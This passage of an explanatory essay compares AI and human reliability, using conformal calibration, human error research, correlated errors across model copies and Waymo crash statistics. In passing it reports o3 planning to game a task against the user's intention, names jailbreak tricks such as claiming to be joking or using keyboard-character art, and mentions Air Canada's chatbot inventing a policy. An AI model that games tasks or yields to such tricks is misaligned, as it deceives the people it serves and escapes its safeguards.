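The 95 percent guarantee applies to all requests, including those with both decisions in the set, which always count as successes. Suppose 60 of 100 requests go to the clerk because both decisions are in the set, and the assistant decides the other 40 and gets five wrong. The right decision was in the set for 95 of the 100 requests, which meets the guarantee, but the assistant got one in eight of its own decisions wrong. Like other guarantees about an average, this one can also hold even if the assistant refuses every day-30 return.

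Stricter guarantees need more calibration cases. With n cases, the method can guarantee a probability of at most n/(n + 1) without including every possible answer, so 99.99 percent requires at least 9,999 cases. Free text is harder because the same right answer can be worded in many ways and there are too many possible answers to list. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) therefore samples several answers and builds the set from those. If the right answer never appears in the samples, the set cannot contain it, so the guarantee is instead that the system either includes the right answer or declines to answer. For large networks, two of the tools in VNN-COMP use conformal methods in place of proofs, but the resulting guarantee is only probabilistic.

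Exchangeability fails when new cases stop resembling the calibration cases. If the assistant confidently refuses every day-30 return, the share of sets containing the right decision would fall from 95 to about 76 percent when the holiday sale raised those returns from 0.5 to 20 percent of requests. The calculation would not show this drop, so the shop would have to notice the change in its requests, or keep checking a sample of recent decisions, and then calibrate again with new cases.

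## Are learned systems less reliable than people trained for a job?

Without the assistant, a clerk would decide the shop's refunds, and clerks make mistakes too. An assistant that gets one request in 1,000 wrong could be better or worse than the clerk, and the shop can't tell which without a comparable figure for people. Such figures are scarce for most jobs, and the best ones are for driving, because governments already count people's crashes and miles.

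### An estimate from fast food

A well-known argument for human reliability comes from *Humans are very reliable agents*, a LessWrong forum post by alyssavance (2022). She proposes that self-driving cars had taken so long, even as image and language models improved quickly, because a driverless car has to match people's worst-case performance, while benchmarks measure average performance. The best models read about 99.9 percent of handwritten digits correctly on a standard test. The United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles, so if a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, only one decision in 10 billion is fatal.

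The post also estimates how often McDonald's employees shout racial slurs at customers. McDonald's serves 70 million people a day, or about 25.6 billion a year. alyssavance assumes that about one such incident a year reaches the news, and that this is a tenth of the total. That gives ten incidents a year, or one per 2.5 billion customers. A language model would have to match that rate to do as well as the staff. By the rule of three, demonstrating it would take 7.5 billion customers without an incident, as many as the chain serves in 107 days. When alyssavance worked on an AI system for the McDonald's drive-through, the company didn't let the language model generate any text, and people approved every spoken line beforehand.

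The estimate depends heavily on the guess that a tenth of incidents reach the news. If the true share is one in 1,000, there are 1,000 incidents a year, or one per 25 million customers. Nobody knows the share, but people leave even serious events unreported. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police.

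The choice of denominator matters as much. Hanover College's lecture notes *PSY 330 Human Factors* (2000) define an error probability as the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for that error. A customer who orders and leaves gives an employee little occasion to shout. If one customer in 1,000 quarrels with the staff, the original estimate becomes one incident per 2.5 million quarrels. With the lower reporting share as well, it becomes one per 25,000 quarrels, which a company could check with 75,000 tests without a failure.

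The driving estimate has the same weakness. It assumes that drivers make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile. A commenter, ArthurB, objects that they make many more decisions than that and can correct most of the bad ones with another decision. Comparing deaths or injuries per mile avoids having to count decisions.

Another commenter, gwern, asks whether the post's figures for gun accidents should include suicides and homicides. alyssavance replies that intentional murder is more like misalignment than error. By that standard, shouting a slur isn't an error either, because the employee presumably knows the rule and breaks it. The estimate therefore shows how rarely staff commit one kind of misconduct, but it is weak evidence of how often they make mistakes such as forgetting an order, giving the wrong change or miscounting the days since a purchase.

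The low rate also depends on the restaurant's managers, who decide whom to hire, watch employees work and dismiss those who abuse customers. The commenter Unnamed makes a similar point about surgery, which was much deadlier before people improved its tools, procedures and training. JBlack replies that if AI systems can't use the same framework, people working within it would still be more reliable. That is a good reason to keep human surgeons, but a fair comparison should also give the AI system whatever supervision would suit it, such as the order checks and clerk reviews that the shop could add to its assistant.

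### How often trained people slip

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants use human reliability analysis to estimate how often operators make ordinary mistakes. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) is a standard reference for this work. In examples that Hanover College takes from it, an operator picks the wrong control from a group of identical, labelled ones 3 times in 1,000, and fails to notice that an item directly in front of them is in the wrong state 1 time in 100. An operator under stress turns a control in the wrong direction half the time if it works the opposite way to what people expect.

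Analysts have often relied on experts' judgment to estimate the probability of human error because they lacked measurements. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has since collected error data from plants, simulators, laboratory experiments and other industries. Error rates also depend on the task, so these apply only loosely to a refund desk. A clerk who pressed the wrong one of two buttons 3 times in 1,000 would make 30 wrong decisions in 10,000 requests, not counting any caused by misread messages, while an assistant with 99.9 percent accuracy would make 10.

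A slip rate of 3 in 1,000 is 7.5 million times the estimated rate of slurs, yet very few slips in a power plant lead to disaster, because people and equipment catch them. Suppose an operator notices 90 percent of their own wrong selections, a colleague notices 90 percent of the rest, and an automatic lock blocks 99 percent of what remains. If these checks work independently, they reduce the error rate from 3 in 1,000 to 3 in 10 million without anyone in the control room having to be that reliable.

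Trained people can also disagree about the same case when a rule calls for judgment. In *Rise of the machines*, a study of driverless cars, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read hundreds of incident reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They accepted an answer when two of the three agreed, and discussed the remaining cases. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) gave a written version of the question to Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a comparable set of reports, the model classified 26.8 percent as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with the researchers' 21.6 percent. Adding or changing details it had been told to ignore altered its answer 18 percent of the time. Nobody ran the same test on the three researchers, so it is unclear whether their answers would have changed less often.

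People who pass a course may not apply it at work, just as a system with a good held-out score may not do well on new inputs. In *Transfer of Training*, Blume, Ford and colleagues (2010) combined 89 studies of how far people use their training on the job. They describe inconsistent measurements and widely varying results across the literature. Grossman (2011) cites an earlier meta-analysis in which training had substantially smaller effects on behaviour at work than on tests of learning. Grossman also repeats a 1982 estimate that only 10 percent of training expenditure transfers to the job. That figure refers to spending, so it doesn't mean that employees forget 90 percent of what they learn.

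QIC-WD's *Umbrella Summary Training Transfer* lists the predictors of better transfer that Blume and colleagues found, including cognitive ability, conscientiousness and greater knowledge after the course. Motivation mattered more for open skills, which people can perform in different ways, than for closed skills, which they should perform identically each time. Applying the 30-day limit is a closed skill and calming an angry customer is an open one, so a bored clerk may still do the first well but the second badly.

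### Training a clerk and training a model

A new clerk can learn the refund rule from one sentence because they have already spent twenty years learning to read, count days and recognise a broken seal. A classifier trained from nothing may need thousands of examples and still get day 30 wrong. A language model has also learned to read before the shop gets it, and it can be given the rule as one sentence in its prompt. In driving, people clearly need less practice. They get a licence after a tiny fraction of one lifetime, whereas Waymo's *Safety Impact*, the driverless taxi company's page of crash statistics, reports that its system has hundreds of human lifetimes of driving experience, including simulation.

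People also use what they know about a request's purpose. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) points out that requests always leave something out, and that a competent person usually knows enough to guess correctly or to ask. A friend sent for coffee might bring a hot one when you wanted it iced. An AI agent, which in the article's example might buy a coffee plantation, has far more ways to get the request wrong.

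Models often know what a person wants, as o3 did when it recognised that its plan to game a task went against the user's intention. Knowing a rule's purpose can also make a person less likely to follow it. A clerk who thinks the 30-day limit exists to keep returned goods saleable might refund sealed headphones on day 31 because the shop can still sell them. Even if the manager approves, the refund breaks the shop's rule, and another clerk may refuse the next customer.

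Models, like people, differ in how willing they are to ask questions or admit ignorance. Some leading models guess far more often than others when they don't know a fact, so developers can evidently train models to guess less. Waymo's cars request help from remote staff in confusing situations, but this works only if the staff answer correctly, and in one of the school-bus cases they didn't.

If a manager explains once that day 30 counts, most clerks will remember. But a deployed language model's weights normally stay fixed until its developer updates them, so a correction made in one conversation doesn't carry over to the next unless the surrounding software saves it. Agents in 2026 can read notes from earlier conversations, and the shop can add a line about day 30 to the prompt. Neither requires retraining, but the agent has to apply the note correctly every time, and a false or outdated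 note can mislead it. A change to the weights lasts longer but risks altering other decisions.

Learned systems have the advantage that one correction can reach every copy. Waymo installed its first school-bus fix on its whole fleet in under two weeks. A taxi company with 3,000 human drivers would have to teach each of them, and some would go on driving as before.

Accountability is harder to replace. A clerk knows that pocketing refunds may lead to dismissal or court, even in situations that training didn't cover. Developers can penalise a model during training, but how far the effect extends to unfamiliar situations depends on how the model generalises. After deployment, the company answers for the model's mistakes, as Air Canada did when its chatbot invented a policy. This gives the company a reason to check the model, but it doesn't deter the model.

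### Mistakes that a person wouldn't make

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that AI errors stand out more for their weirdness than for their number or severity. People mostly make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and is likely to admit to not knowing calculus. Tiredness and distraction also make human mistakes somewhat predictable. Schneier and Sanders say that language models make mistakes at seemingly random times and that these mistakes don't cluster by topic, so a model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats. They add that models are just as confident when they are wrong.

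Newer evidence contradicts the claim that learned systems' errors don't cluster, at least for individual tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes on Humanity's First Exam were concentrated in a few question families, and Claude Opus 5's failures on business tasks were concentrated in some of the tasks. Most people find the First Exam questions easy, so the errors often cluster where a person wouldn't think to look for them.

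The claim about confidence is also less true than it was. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration has improved in recent agents. But on open-ended research, the agents haven't become noticeably better at assigning lower confidence to the tasks they fail.

Schneier and Sanders describe several model errors that are more like human errors than they first seem. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, but it also changes people's answers in opinion polls. Some models remember the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle. Many tricks for getting round a model's rules, such as claiming to be joking, also work on people, though others, such as spelling out a forbidden request in pictures made of keyboard characters, don't.

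The differences matter because workplaces have built their safeguards around human mistakes. Casinos rotate their dealers because people get worse at a task when they repeat it for too long, and hospital staff count surgical instruments to avoid leaving any inside a patient. dadadarren, a commenter on alyssavance's post, argues that everyday jobs have evolved around human patterns of error, so replacing the person without changing the job can cause problems. For example, a shop's manager might review only large refunds, trusting clerks to handle the small ones. If an AI assistant replaces the clerks and fails on messages with typing errors, many of its mistakes will be small refunds that nobody reviews. The manager would do better to also check a random sample of refunds of every size.

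### Copies share their errors

Employees differ in what they learned, what they remember and how tired they are. Copies of one model have the same parameters, so given the same prompt and message, they assign practically the same probability to each possible answer. Random sampling can still make their outputs differ, but if one copy has learned to stop refunding after day 29, all of them have.

Suppose a newly trained model has a 1 percent chance of getting day 30 wrong, and each newly trained clerk independently has the same chance. A shop with 100 clerks and a shop with 100 copies of the model both expect one faulty decision-maker on average, but the spread around that average differs:

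clerks: standard deviation = √(100 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 1

copies: standard deviation = 100 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10

The shop with clerks will usually have at most two who misunderstand the rule. The shop with copies has a 99 percent chance of having no fault and a 1 percent chance of refusing every day-30 customer. A customer who asks a second clerk will nearly always get the right answer, but a second copy would repeat the first one's refusal. A fraudster who finds a wording that fools one copy can also use it on all the others.

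But a shared fault is easier to notice and repair. If the shop gets 50 day-30 returns a month, a faulty model refuses all 50 customers, and their complaints will soon reveal a pattern. One faulty clerk among 100 would see such a return about once every two months and could go on refusing them for years. Employees can also share a fault. If the training manual gives the limit as "fewer than 30 days", every clerk who follows it will make the same mistake.

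Shared errors are most dangerous when the harm is immediate and irreversible, because the company has no time to learn from complaints. Waymo's 2025 update gave more than 3,000 cars the same fault in handling school buses. Using several different models reduces the risk, but less than hiring several people might, because separately trained models can learn the same shortcut.

### Crashes per mile

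Driving allows the closest comparison because researchers can measure crashes per mile for both people and machines on similar roads. A self-driving car relies on learned parts, other software and remote staff, so the results don't measure the reliability of a neural network on its own.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) is the latest peer-reviewed comparison for Waymo and covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates than human drivers of crashes with any reported injury, an airbag deployment or a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96 percent lower (95 percent confidence interval 87 to 99). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo's cars than for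 human drivers. Waymo employees carried out the study, using public crash reports and the company's own mileage data.

Teoh and colleagues, who work for IIHS, reached a similar conclusion by another method. Until June 2025, companies had to report even tiny bumps involving driverless cars, so the researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's miles in each city, to account for its different mix of cities, changes the reduction only to about 67 percent.

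The gap varied between cities. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. It was 3 percent higher in Austin, but that figure is based on two crashes. Waymo's rate of collisions with cyclists was 19 percent higher, but that figure is based on only three crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere from 62 percent lower to 3.7 times as high.

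The size of the advantage also depends on how researchers construct the human benchmark. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Waymo adds an allowance for crashes that people don't report, which raises the rate by nearly half, and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues used reported crashes across the whole urban area. They also left out Waymo's minor injury crashes. Waymo's injury crash rate is lower than the human rate in both comparisons, by 76 percent on their figures and by 90 percent on the company's.

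Neither benchmark describes people trained for the job. Both include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and ArthurB argues that a driverless car should have to beat an alert, rested driver. Another commenter, Douglas_Knight, replies that the cars should be compared with the average of the drivers they replace, and that a taxi service replaces taxi drivers, who are probably sober. Waymo says no public data allow a comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

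Newer human-driven cars are a somewhat tougher benchmark because they have better safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims for Waymo cars were 92 percent less frequent than for all human drivers, and 90 percent less frequent than for drivers of the latest cars.

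Part of the difference in injuries comes from empty cars rather than driving skill. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved a Waymo with nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang, who studied driverless cars from several companies, found that 28 percent of their fairly serious crashes injured someone, compared with 66 percent for human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with people inside raised their share to 44 percent, which removes about 42 percent of the gap. Empty cars can't explain Waymo's lower rate of airbag deployments, though, because the airbags work whether or not anyone is in the car.

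Jang also found that driverless cars have a different mix of crashes. The share of their crashes that involved only one vehicle was between a fifth and just over half of the share for human drivers, depending on the definitions used. In fairly serious rear-end collisions, the driverless car hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers, the two were equally common. These findings support Schneier and Sanders's view that machines and people fail in different ways. Here the difference is mostly that the machines seldom make some common human mistakes.

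By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. It reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, and about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. Waymo considers this too few miles to compare deaths alone, so alyssavance's original comparison, which used traffic deaths, remains unsettled. The results apply only to the places and conditions covered, which included no freeways and hardly any snow.

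Crash rates measure harm and leave out most traffic violations. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone isn't counted, whether a person or a computer is driving. So Waymo's cars can crash less often than people while following some traffic laws less reliably.
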